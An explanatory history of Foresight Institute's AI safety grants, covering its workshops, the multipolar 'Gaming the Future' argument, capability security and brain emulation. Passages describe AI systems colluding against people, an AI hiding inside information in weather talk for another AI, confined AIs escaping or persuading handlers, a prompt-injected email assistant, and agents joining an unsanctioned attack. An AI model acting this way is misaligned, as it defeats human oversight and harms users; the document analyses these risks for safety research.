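# Why Foresight Institute began funding AI safety research

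## From nanotechnology to AI workshops: Foresight Institute before the grants, 1986 to 2023

Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that supports early work on powerful technologies. In August 2023 it opened a grant program for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It planned to give about $1 million a year to work in three areas: neurotechnology, including the emulation of brains in software; computer security and cryptography; and simulations and game theory for a world with many AI systems. It later called these areas "under-explored and under-funded" when it asked for donations on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects.

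The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded Foresight in 1986 (one of its later reports gives the year as 1987). Also in 1986, Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the book that made molecular nanotechnology widely known. The idea was to build machines from individual molecules and use them to make other things with atomic precision. Since 1993 Foresight has awarded the Feynman Prize for work in the field. The chemist Fraser Stoddart, a past winner, shared a Nobel Prize in 2016 for research on molecular machines.

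Foresight had reason to think about catastrophe from the start, because a technology that can build almost anything cheaply can also build weapons. A few people in a small laboratory could in theory build dangerous molecular machines, whereas nuclear weapons take resources that few individuals could afford. By 2017 the concern had spread to computers. That year Peterson gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice. According to Foresight's blog summary, Peterson argued that computers were fundamentally insecure and that the only effective remedy was to move to operating systems designed for security from the ground up. Peterson had just made the same case at length in a paper on cyber, nanotechnology and AI risks, written with Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann.

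Peterson, Miller and Duettmann shaped most of what follows. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), a report on a 2023 meeting, includes their biographies. Peterson has a chemistry degree from MIT, is a former president of Foresight and coined the term "open-source software". Miller is a computer scientist, formerly at Google and now chief scientist of the software company Agoric. He was the main designer of E, a programming language based on capability-based security, in which each component of a program can use only the resources it has been explicitly given. Duettmann took a master's degree at the London School of Economics with a focus on AI safety, and later became Foresight's president and chief executive.

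Their meetings used a few key terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and AGI timelines are estimates of how soon it will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. A singleton is a single agent or power that dominates the world. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems and their owners hold power and none dominates.

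### Three strategy meetings, 2017 to 2019

On August 10, 2017, Foresight brought 22 people together in San Francisco to discuss AGI timelines and policy. Many came from institutes that studied long-term risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Others worked at OpenAI, Google Brain or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on the meeting, Duettmann (2017) wrote that Foresight held it because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner.

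The participants' own estimates ran from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of zero came from people who counted civilization as an existing superintelligence or thought the working definition already covered some primitive AGI. Many participants put significant weight on less than 25 years, and the group did not dismiss 5 to 10. Nobody had much confidence in these estimates, so Duettmann recommended safety work that would be useful across a wide range of dates, with some extra effort for work that would be urgent if timelines were short. Foresight gave the same reason for its grants six years later.

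The group then turned to three high-risk scenarios: flaws in cybersecurity, near-term uses of AI such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, and a failure of the great powers to cooperate on AGI. The argument for treating cybersecurity as an AI safety problem is that even if researchers solve alignment, and an AGI has exactly the goals they intended, it still runs on ordinary hardware and software. Hackers could break in and reprogram it, or a bug could distort how it carries out its goals. It could also find flaws in its own code and use them to get out of confinement. Such failures do limited damage with narrow AI, but with AGI there might be no chance to correct them and try again.

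Duettmann wrote that most of the remedies, including capability-based security, had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but adoption was difficult because companies had already built a multi-trillion-dollar ecosystem on insecure foundations. She called the field neglected relative to its potential impact, an early version of the claim Foresight later made for its grant areas. But many of the citations in this part of the white paper are to a paper Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote the same year, so it is weak evidence that the other participants reached the same view independently. The group discussed at least one objection, that if computers stay hackable, the leader in an AI race can slow a rival down without bombing anyone. Others replied that such an attack could destabilize everything else, and the group did not settle the matter.

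Foresight's guests in 2017 also disagreed about whether a world with one dominant power or many would be better. Those who favored a multipolar world pointed to totalitarian regimes and to the corrupting effect of concentrated power. Their opponents answered that a world with many rivals is stable only if defense beats offense throughout, because anyone with a brief lead in weapons has a reason to strike before losing it. They added that a single front-runner would have room to slow down for safety. Foresight's later grants for "safe multipolar AI scenarios" favor the multipolar side.

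For the next meeting, 72% of survey respondents chose coordination as the topic, especially among the great powers. About fifty people took part in 2018, now including DeepMind researchers and specialists on China. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report on that meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues explained that the topic was chosen to gain time. They argued that ethics, alignment and cybersecurity are all hard, and that developers in a race will cut corners on them. If the developers can coordinate first, they will have more time to work on these problems.

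The recommendations were mostly modest and diplomatic, such as early cooperation on low-stakes issues to set a precedent for harder ones. The chapters on technology were more specific. Duettmann and colleagues urged the use of seL4, an operating system kernel whose security has been mathematically proven, though they noted that the proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware. They also wanted AI safety groups to approach people in cryptocurrency, who cared about privacy and security and had money that might far exceed traditional funding. In their conclusions, they named cybersecurity as one of three priorities, because no agreement between powers can hold if its parties are vulnerable to cyberattack.

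The third meeting, on June 20, 2019, again drew about fifty people, from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. They asked how to recast adversarial questions about AI in cooperative terms. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the meeting's report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reached only the general conclusion that people need to get better at cooperating, but two of the sessions matter for the later grants.

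In one, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a draft of the book that became *Gaming the Future*. They proposed to prevent a singleton from taking over by keeping many kinds of human and software intelligences in voluntary, mutually beneficial exchange, supported by secure computers. In the other, the economist Robin Hanson led a discussion of what could go wrong in such a world. The participants' most urgent worry was that small groups could kill everyone, followed in order by a loss of human influence, permanent conflict, and competition so fierce that it destroys human values or even consciousness. The people around Foresight therefore had a list of objections to the multipolar idea four years before they funded work on it.

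At the same meeting, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reviewed about two dozen proposed projects for beneficial AGI. He said that funding was scarce, but less of a constraint than in much of the nonprofit world, and that the projects lacked capable people to lead them.

### The turn to security and cryptography

In its appeal to donors, Foresight Institute dated its shift toward security and cryptography to 2020. That date is probably too exact. Security had been on the agenda at all three strategy meetings, and Foresight Institute's overview of its AI meetings lists no workshop for 2020. The change in participants is better documented. The overview describes an Intelligent Cooperation Group of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs from computer science, machine learning and "cryptocommerce", or trade that runs on cryptographic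 tools. The group held a series of recorded seminars in 2021, with keynotes that roughly followed the unpublished book draft.

Two technical meetings came next. Miller chaired the first, which brought more than sixty people to San Francisco on October 4 and 5, 2022. Many of them built blockchains or worked on cryptography at companies such as Protocol Labs and Worldcoin, and a few came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Duettmann and King (2022) wrote in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* that the area where these technologies meet was underfunded and that specialists in each field were overlooking it, but they gave no figures.

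The second meeting took place at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on July 10 and 11, 2023. Foresight invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders and asked them how cryptography and security can protect cooperation among people, and how to extend that protection to cooperation between people and AI systems. Jan Leike presented OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation spoke about AI systems that act for different people and must deal with one another.

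At both meetings, participants split into working groups and proposed projects. In 2023 they also voted for the most promising ones.

| Meeting | Project | What the group proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Decision auctions | Couples, housemates or colleagues put dollar values on the outcomes they prefer |
| 2022 | ZK ML | Many parties train a model together while their data and the model stay private |
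| 2022 | Digital Ghosts | Language models stand in for a busy or dead person, or for a whole group |
| 2022 | Norm Hardy Prize | A yearly award for software in which the easy way to act is the secure way |
| 2022 | Reforming academic incentives | A prediction market bets on which research experts will value in a hundred years |
| 2022 | Modeling theory of change | Language models help officials to choose a course of action and explain it |
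| 2022 | Windfall Trust | A legal entity receives extreme profits from AI and shares them out worldwide |
| 2023, winner | Mapping discourse | Software turns texts, podcasts and videos into maps of arguments |
| 2023, winner | Personalized AI assistants | An assistant learns from personal data without giving it away |
| 2023, winner | Preventing collusion | Researchers catalog and simulate the ways AI systems might conspire against people |
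| 2023 | Marginal governance improvement | Deliberation tools help bodies such as school boards and Wikipedia to decide |
| 2023 | Formalizing boundaries | Researchers define personal and other boundaries so that machines can respect them |
| 2023 | Robust ID system | Secure devices and cryptographic keys confirm who authorized a message |
| 2023 | Positive futures | A blog shows off helpful uses of AI, such as warnings about scams |

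Much of the 2022 list has little to do with AI safety. Decision auctions are a way for a household to choose a restaurant without resentment, and the proposal on academic incentives would apply just as well without AI. The 2023 work is more closely related to AI safety, especially the project on collusion. That group looked at how AI systems might pass each other hidden messages, and suggested varying the systems' goals and regularly replacing some of the systems so that collusion has less time to develop. It warned that measures against collusion could interfere with cooperation that people want, and that tools for detecting collusion could also be used for surveillance.

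Foresight first presented the grant program at this meeting. Duettmann and colleagues recorded that this was before the official launch and that Foresight encouraged the participants to apply, either with the projects they had just developed together or with others.

### The fellowship

Foresight was meanwhile choosing people to support, and announced its first ten Foresight Fellows in March 2017. *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence* (Foresight Institute, 2017) lists six who worked in chemistry, protein engineering or molecular machines. Of the other four, one worked on machine ethics, one on mind uploading, and two on space and longevity. Foresight judged candidates on technical ability, originality, experience and potential impact, and looked for technologies that the media undervalued. In February 2018 it offered another ten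 places on much the same terms (Foresight Institute, 2018).

The fellows received a year of mentoring, introductions and invitations to events, but apparently no salary. Foresight Institute's *Congratulations Foresight Fellows 2017!* says they took part "while working full-time in their field", and in *Apply to Foresight's 2023 Fellowship Program* the institute also expected fellows to stay in their existing careers. By 2023, applicants could choose an "Intelligent Cooperation" category for work on computing, cryptography and AI. The current terms, in the institute's *Foresight Fellowship*, include paid travel to one workshop and one conference and set no minimum amount of work. None of these pages lists a stipend, but none explicitly rules one out.

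It is less certain who started the fellowship. In a short biography for prospective donors, Foresight Institute credited Duettmann with initiating it in 2017. The original announcement quotes Steve Burgess, then Foresight's president, and does not mention Duettmann. The two accounts are compatible, since staff often start programs that a president announces, but the evidence that Duettmann started this one comes from the later account.

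### What the grant program inherited

Foresight cited the fellowship to donors as evidence that Duettmann knew how to select and support researchers. This was partly fair, because by 2023 Foresight had years of practice in spotting unusual people early. But if it chose a fellow poorly, it lost only some mentoring time and perhaps the price of a plane ticket. It had shown much less ability, at least in these programs, to judge a research budget or check whether money had produced results, and a grant program needs both.

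The network is easier to document. Three of the 2018 fellows, Ryan Carey, Peter Scheyer and Roman Yampolskiy, attended that year's AGI meeting, and Yampolskiy later edited a book on superintelligence with Duettmann. Dan Girshovich attended the 2019 meeting as a guest and now mentors fellows. Foresight Institute told donors that technical advisors put grant applications through "a rigorous vetting process", but did not name the advisors there, so it is hard to tell how many came from the meetings.

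Two of the three grant areas closely follow the workshops' topics. Collusion among AI systems and principal-agent problems both went from a working group in July 2023 into the description of the multipolar area. Principal-agent problems arise when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own, and a session in 2019 had already marked them for study. The workshops had always covered security and cryptography. They had much less to do with the neurotechnology area, though they included the Digital Ghosts proposal of 2022 and a 2023 talk on brain-computer interfaces that dealt mainly with privacy. Foresight had pursued neurotechnology elsewhere, in its program on the subject and at a separate workshop on brain emulation.

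## The case for many AI systems that check one another, 2017 to 2022

The reasoning behind Foresight's later grants for security and multipolar AI dates from 2017. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed that people stop looking for the one right goal to give a superintelligent AI and instead fit many AI systems into the arrangements that already keep people, companies and governments more or less in check. They expanded the idea into a book in 2022.

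### Civilization as a superintelligence

The argument starts from an unusual measure of intelligence, the range of problems a system can solve when someone poses them from outside. In a thought experiment published in 1988, Miller and Drexler imagined putting something in a box, passing problems in through a window and offering rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person will solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization will solve far more than a person. By this measure, civilization is already a superintelligence, with people, institutions and software as its parts.

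Peterson and colleagues thought this superintelligence had a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions, rather than a utility function (a single ranking of outcomes to maximize). People usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a society that runs mostly on voluntary deals tends toward changes that are Pareto-preferred, meaning they make someone better off and no one worse off.

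The authors repeatedly qualify this claim with the word "imperfectly." The qualifier is necessary because a sale can benefit both a factory and its customers while the factory's smoke harms the neighbors. The claim is about a long-run tendency, which they support with the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that voluntary dealings have gradually displaced coercion.

If civilization already serves human interests tolerably well, the safest course is to add AI to it without replacing it. Different parties would deploy many AI systems at once, for different purposes, and no single system could dominate. Most of the systems would best reach their goals by cooperating, as most people do.

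Peterson and colleagues set this against the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As they present it, Bostrom's main worry is a "hard takeoff", in which one AGI suddenly pulls ahead, takes over the world and pursues whatever goal it has. The outcome then depends on whether its designers chose the right goal. Peterson and colleagues agreed that a hard takeoff was both more likely and more dangerous than a slow one, but they disliked relying on designers to choose the right goal. Designers would first have to settle what people want, or ought to want. Philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years, and the technology might well arrive before they agree. Yudkowsky had also suggested a more limited AI that only carries out tasks, but even that requires a partial theory of what is good, and he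 called it "insanely difficult".

They also replied more directly that designers who can control the first AGI well enough to give it the right goal can also stop it from taking over, and should use the breakthrough to create many AIs instead. This doesn't quite follow. A company might be able to set its own system's goals and still have no way to spread that system's abilities around the world before a rival acts. The many AIs also need goals, and if none of them does what its owner wants, the result is a large number of misaligned systems. The plan does lower the standard that alignment has to meet. An AI that reviews contracts for one firm only has to serve that firm's purposes reasonably well, so nobody has to write down what is good for humanity.

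Peterson and colleagues themselves saw another gap in the argument. They expected human skills to lose most or all of their economic value after AGI, while owners of capital earned extraordinary returns. This is a serious problem because civilization serves people only when they have skills or property to trade. They favored an eccentric solution, Drexler's "Inheritance Day." Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space, and trusts would hold most of this inheritance and release it gradually. Peterson and colleagues preferred this to redistributing existing wealth because nobody would have to give anything up.

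### Why security comes first

In a world of many AIs, rules have to prevent much of the harm that Bostrom relies on the AI's goal to prevent, and those rules are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Even if the first AGI is perfectly confined, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. After that, only other systems can make it follow the rules, and it will be good at finding flaws in those systems.

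*5. Uphold Voluntarism*, the security chapter of the updated book, explains capability-based security by comparing it to handing over a parcel. You could give a delivery company the keys to your house so that a driver can collect the parcel, but the driver could then take anything else. It is safer to hand over the parcel yourself. Most operating systems do the equivalent of giving out the keys. A program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a program that only needs to sort a list can also delete all that person's files. In a capability system, the program receives only a reference to the list. The reference both identifies the list and carries the permission to use it, and the program can pass it on to another program. This limits the damage a program can do, whether it is malicious or just badly written.

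Peterson and colleagues went further and claimed that formal security doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is, because even a superintelligence can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. Their best example was seL4, the mathematically proven kernel that Foresight's 2018 report recommended. A team of professional attackers had also looked for an exploitable flaw in it and made no progress. A proof can rest on a false assumption, and attackers can miss something, but these are different kinds of failure, so the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

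The claim holds, but only for the part of the system that someone has proved secure. Programs that run on top of that part can still have bugs. The DAO, for example, was an investment program that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Hackers used a bug in it to take $60 million in Ethereum's currency, although Ethereum itself worked as designed.

The hardware may also be insecure, since a manufacturer can build a secret trapdoor into a chip. Peterson and colleagues considered defending against this with an open-source processor laid out randomly on each chip, so that no single act of tampering would corrupt most copies. They estimated that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten. They also said that a security mechanism that costs even 3% more is very unlikely to be widely adopted.

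Proofs about a kernel don't protect the people who use the system from manipulation. Bostrom had warned that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it. The 2017 paper called that degree of gullibility implausible but suggested experiments to test it. The updated chapter acknowledges that attackers can use phishing to obtain capabilities as well as passwords, and can trick people into misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

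To get secure systems adopted, they proposed a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A new system grows inside the old one, works alongside it and eventually makes it obsolete, as personal computers did with mainframes. For example, seL4 can run the older operating system Linux inside a confined compartment, so users can keep their existing software. They also hoped that blockchains would be a good place to develop secure software, because thieves attack them constantly and weak programs fail early. There is less pressure elsewhere, because a small company is rarely worth attacking, and by the time it has grown into a target it can afford to manage its insecurity without fixing it.

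Peterson and colleagues expected this relative calm to end before AGI, once attackers had software that could find unknown flaws by itself. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, that organizations were racing to patch flaws AI had found. The rush to patch also fits Peterson and colleagues' expectation that, in an emergency, people would put more effort into familiar methods and avoid rebuilding on new foundations.

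### What the book added

Foresight Institute's 182-page *Gaming the Future* came out in 2022. In October 2024, Duettmann began posting a simplified version on the forum LessWrong, partly as context for Foresight's AI grants (Duettmann 2024, *Gaming the Future*). The authors also revised the original online text. Its AI chapter, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, discusses research from after 2022, so not all of it dates from the first edition.

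That chapter contains an argument against a singleton that applies before anyone builds one. If a country with nuclear weapons believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can, even if AGI turns out to be impossible. In 2017 the authors had made a similar argument about defenses against nanotechnology.

This is a good argument against racing to build a singleton, but it is less clearly an argument for building many AI systems that check one another. A frightened government may not be able to tell whether the laboratory pulling ahead plans one dominant system or a million modest ones. The authors respond that competition in intelligence is dangerous only when someone can use a lead to commit violence. If computers are secure and many physical defense systems monitor one another, they argue, a lead in AI will bring profits but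 not make conquest possible. But in 2017 they had conceded that whoever could first deploy such a physical shield might use the advantage to attack, and they saw "no simple answer" to that problem.

The authors take the US Constitution as their model for holding powerful agents in check. They had already used it in the 2017 paper, where they called the strategy "depessimizing" because the founders mainly wanted to avoid tyranny and didn't try to design a perfect government. In the online chapter they connect it to computer security. The Constitution gave each official only the power needed for the job, much as a capability system gives a program only the access it needs, and it set institutions against one another. This made government slower, which the authors think was worth it.

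They also suggest ways for AI developers to check one another without giving away secrets. Developers and others with a stake in AI could agree on standards. Each developer would then test its models on its own computers, over a network that protects privacy, and share only the results. An evaluator could confirm that a model met the standard without seeing how it worked, but would still need some assurance that the tested model was the one the developer deployed. The authors accept that using these privacy technologies on a large scale is too expensive for now, and expect adoption to start in specialized niches.

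### Delegating a task to an AI agent

For everyday dealings between people and AIs, the authors use six techniques that Miller had worked out with the economist Bill Tulloh. The techniques are meant to address the principal-agent problems that participants had discussed at the workshops. Whoever makes a request can select the agent, inspect its internals, allow it certain actions, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects.

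Suppose a baker wants an AI agent to order next month's flour. She selects one with a good record at other bakeries. It might still have a flaw that no one has run into yet, so she has a specialist inspect its code and test it. The specialist might miss something, so she allows the agent to spend only up to $600 with three suppliers, and doesn't give it her bank password. Because it could still spend the $600 on the wrong flour, she explains which grade she needs and by what date, and tells it to ask before accepting a substitute. A supplier might offer the agent's maker a kickback, so she rewards the maker with a fee only if the right flour arrives on time. Finally, she monitors deliveries and prices and publishes a review, which helps the next baker select an agent.

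Each technique covers some of the weaknesses of the others, so the authors recommend using them together. They also claimed in 2017 that the approach doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. That is true of the spending limit if the software enforcing it is secure, but much less true of the other five techniques. A very capable agent could behave well during the tests, exploit a gap in the baker's instructions and make a bad delivery look like a good one.

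Foresight Institute's online chapter acknowledges part of this problem. It points out that no contract covers every situation, and that people fill the gaps with shared norms. People also feel shame and are fairly bad at hiding their motives. An AI might have none of these limits.

### Would the AIs side with one another?

In June 2022, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) listed reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. Points 34 and 35 are about plans that rely on several AIs. Yudkowsky argued that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, but superintelligences may be able to reason about one another's. He therefore thought that the natural outcome of a world with twenty superintelligences plus humanity was for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

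Yudkowsky's example is an AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that kills everyone, even if the two never exchange a message. This works only between agents that can verify such commitments, and Yudkowsky said human-level intelligences can't. So point 35 is no objection to using weaker AIs to check one another, but it applies once they can verify such commitments.

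A month later, the blogger Peter McCluskey responded to both Yudkowsky and the book in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). He expected the truth to lie somewhere between them and couldn't tell which was closer. He thought that AIs would probably cooperate better with each other than with people, because they could exchange complex concepts directly and settle deals in seconds. In his view, the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. He compared people's future position to that of cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and even pay for their medical care, but have no say when humans coordinate to spay them.

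McCluskey also asked what would make AIs keep to voluntary dealings, or even agree on which dealings are voluntary. All computers give off heat. If there were enough AIs to warm the Earth and restrict biological life, would that count as an involuntary interaction? The authors offer computer security as a partial answer. It can block many kinds of theft and sabotage, but it doesn't settle who has a right to a cool planet.

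McCluskey's third complaint was that the book gave little advice on preventing collusion, which the plan depends on. He turned to Drexler, who had suggested having varied systems compete with and criticize one another, resetting their memories between tasks, and giving each only the information it needs. McCluskey thought these measures affordable but doubted that a typical developer would bother with them. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

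McCluskey and the authors also disagreed about values. The book described even the best outcome of a singleton as one to "prevent at all costs". McCluskey replied that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. If a multipolar world carried a higher risk of extinction, he and the authors might agree on all the probabilities and still choose differently.

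The authors now concede more to this side, though they don't mention *AGI Ruin*. In the revised chapter, they discuss research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that AIs able to read each other's source code might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to. They see a chance to build better institutions this way, but also a danger that AIs will "out-cooperate" humans.

They also describe an experiment by De Witt and colleagues on hidden messages. An AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A person would probably have missed the hint, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice.

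Their reply to the danger is fairly weak. They say that people may have to grow into a society with such agents, and that AIs could still gain from trading with us even if they were better at everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, by which a party that is worse at everything can still specialize in what it does least badly. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that a much stronger party would choose trade over theft. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, which predicted that humans would have "little comparative advantage" after AGI and proposed giving them capital for that reason.

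Later work suggests the problem is broader. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Better tools for cooperation should help with miscoordination and conflict but could make collusion easier.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without collusion or a sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers and citizens, and that need weakens as AI takes over those roles. This challenges the first step of the 2017 argument. Civilization may have stayed roughly aligned with human interests because it needed humans. If so, its record is a poor guide to how it will behave when it no longer needs them. Inheritance Day would at least give people property, but they would still need institutions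 willing to protect it.

In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of AI agents had joined in an unsanctioned attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale against the rules. However, it is a weak test of whether diverse agents would do the same, because all of these agents came from OpenAI, while the book imagines agents with different makers, owners and goals. People would also have to maintain this diversity, since agents with different owners may still run on the same few models.

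## The launch in August 2023: three areas and the reasons for each

Foresight began funding work on these ideas in August 2023. It also offered grants for brain emulation, which has a separate origin and is much more speculative.

Guests at the July workshop had already heard about the program. Foresight Institute launched it publicly in August, according to its review of the year. It announced the program in a newsletter, *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, and on several forums. On LessWrong, it called the areas "potentially under-explored" and asked for projects that could make a difference "within short timelines".

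### The timing and the money

Foresight started the program when it did partly because AGI seemed closer. At a workshop in May, Lisa Thiergart of SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI arrives from ten years to five. Foresight had also received money to give away.

It is unclear who gave the money. In its Manifund appeal, Foresight Institute mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year for the program but didn't name the donor. The investor Jaan Tallinn is an obvious possibility, since Tallinn funds much AI safety work and has advised Foresight's fellows. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends many of Tallinn's grants, lists nothing for Foresight in either of its 2023 rounds, and its listings of $80,000 in 2022 and $51,000 in 2024 are far less than the program needed. Tallinn or anyone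 else could have given outside the fund.

Tax records don't settle the question, because US charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of the 2024 tax return, shows that revenue rose by about $1.15 million between 2022 and 2023. A new donation of about the right size could explain the increase, but it could also have other causes.

The donor's identity matters because someone who earmarks money may also help decide how to spend it. Foresight told later donors that they could support just one of the areas. The original donor may also have favored particular areas, so it is hard to say how much Foresight itself chose them.

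### Applying for a grant

Applicants sent a description of their background, a short summary of the project with a budget, and at least two references. Foresight considered applications as they arrived and aimed to reply within eight weeks. It also invited proposals for research into why an area might be a bad choice.

Duettmann ran the program with two co-directors. Beatrice Erkers was chief of operations, and Niamh Peren, the chief of strategy and innovation, had a special interest in brain-computer interfaces. Foresight had only six employees in 2024. It relied on technical advisors to assess proposals in fields as far apart as neuroscience and cryptography, and it regularly checked whether grantees were meeting their milestones.

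The process later became more formal. By the end of 2024 it had quarterly deadlines, according to Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*. The institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) describes a first stage of "peer review", which is an in-house check that the proposal fits the program. Proposals that pass go to the technical advisors, and a screening interview follows.

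In its 2025 request for proposals, *AI Safety Grant RFP*, Foresight Institute encouraged speculative projects with a high risk of failure and a large possible benefit. A small funder can reasonably take such risks, but they make the program hard to judge by its results, since many projects could fail even if Foresight had chosen well.

### A prize for usable security

Alongside the grants, Foresight Institute launched the Norm Hardy Prize, worth $10,000 a year, with money from Agoric and the blockchain company Protocol Labs. The idea came from Foresight's 2022 workshop. Miller, Duettmann and Agoric's chief executive, Dean Tribble, were among those who proposed it, and by 2024 Tribble was on Foresight's board.

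*Norm Hardy Prize*, Foresight Institute's original proposal, connects easy-to-use security to the book's central principle that cooperation is meaningfully voluntary only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Someone who clicks through a confusing permission screen, for example, hasn't given informed consent.

Hardy, a computer scientist, identified the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program holds permissions from several people and one of those people tricks it into using a permission that came from someone else. AI assistants can have the same problem. For example, an assistant with access to your email might read a web page containing hidden instructions and forward your messages to a stranger. Capability-based security can help because it ties each permission to a particular purpose.

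However, the winning projects have had little to do with AI. In January 2024, Foresight Institute (2024) gave the first prize to Covid Watch, which designed a way for phones to warn people that they had been near someone with COVID-19. The phones exchanged random codes and checked for matches themselves, so no central authority had to track anyone. The 2025 prize went to Yuvraj Agarwal, Pardis Emami-Naeini and Lorrie Faith Cranor for security labels on household devices, which The American Bazaar compared to nutrition labels on food.

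### Brain emulation as a race against AGI

To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. If this worked, the software would think and act like the person whose brain they had scanned. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, an earlier report, said brain emulation was far beyond current capabilities and might not be feasible even in theory.

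Foresight hoped that more funding could produce emulations before unaligned AGI was built. An emulation of a decent person should start with that person's values, so nobody would have to work out how to program them in. Emulations could then help with alignment research or help humanity compete with AGI.

The idea came from Foresight's neurotechnology program. Early in 2023, Foresight was already advertising a workshop on using emulation to create software with human values. It invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on May 22 and 23. Duettmann chaired the workshop with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Neither Miller nor Peterson is on the list of participants.

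Foresight Institute's workshop report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), came out after the grants launched, but it describes emulation in almost the same words as the grant program does, as human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". A follow-up meeting in Berkeley in May 2024 drew 60 experts, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI*.

The workshop report presents the plan as differential technology development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It lists three conditions for success: AGI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and that effort does not create other serious dangers.

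Foresight's reason for acting in 2023 therefore counts against this part of its program. If AGI is close, emulation has to be even closer.

Speakers at the workshop disagreed widely about how long emulation would take. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, thought someone might upload a human brain within five years, by 2028. He estimated that scanning every synapse (junction between neurons) would take a year and cost less than $100 million. At the other extreme, one working group expected a complete model, including the brain's non-neuronal cells, to take fifty years.

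A wiring diagram leaves out a lot, which is part of the difficulty. Barry Bentley, another speaker, described recordings from the worm *C. elegans* in which a synapse connected only about 1% of the pairs of neurons that were active together. Other kinds of signal may therefore matter a great deal, and a scan of the connections alone would miss them.

The participants' own projects also suggest that human emulation was far off. They gave second place to a plan to find the simplest possible set of neurons, emulate it and check whether a memory had survived. The group budgeted between $550,000 and just under $1 million for this.

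Researchers have since made progress on mapping. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimeter of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and even a complete diagram would have the gap that Bentley described.

#### The cheaper version

Lo-fi emulation is supposed to save time by skipping most of the neuroscience. One workshop group wanted to film and record a mouse throughout its life and train a neural network to behave like it. When the mouse was two years old, they would give it and its "virtual twin" the same new tasks and compare their reactions. They would then scan the mouse's brain to check that the two worked alike. The group expected this to cost about $10 million.

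Foresight offered grants for the same basic idea, training a model on video of an animal's life without using data from its brain. Its short description for applicants did not mention the final brain scan, which is an important check because very different minds can produce the same behavior. Suppose a camera follows two people for years and neither ever steals, one because he is honest and the other because he never has a safe opportunity. The video would not contain the information needed to train a model to copy one person's motives rather than the other's.

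The main weakness of the lo-fi approach is that the emulation may not have human values. A full emulation should have them because it copies the brain that produces them, but a lo-fi emulation copies only what the person did. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people have written, and developers still have to align them.

#### The risk of helping the wrong kind of AI

Brain research could also make AI more dangerous. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared three routes to AGI.

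| Route | How people would build it | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Programmers devise the algorithms | Human values are very hard to specify, but the design is relatively clean |
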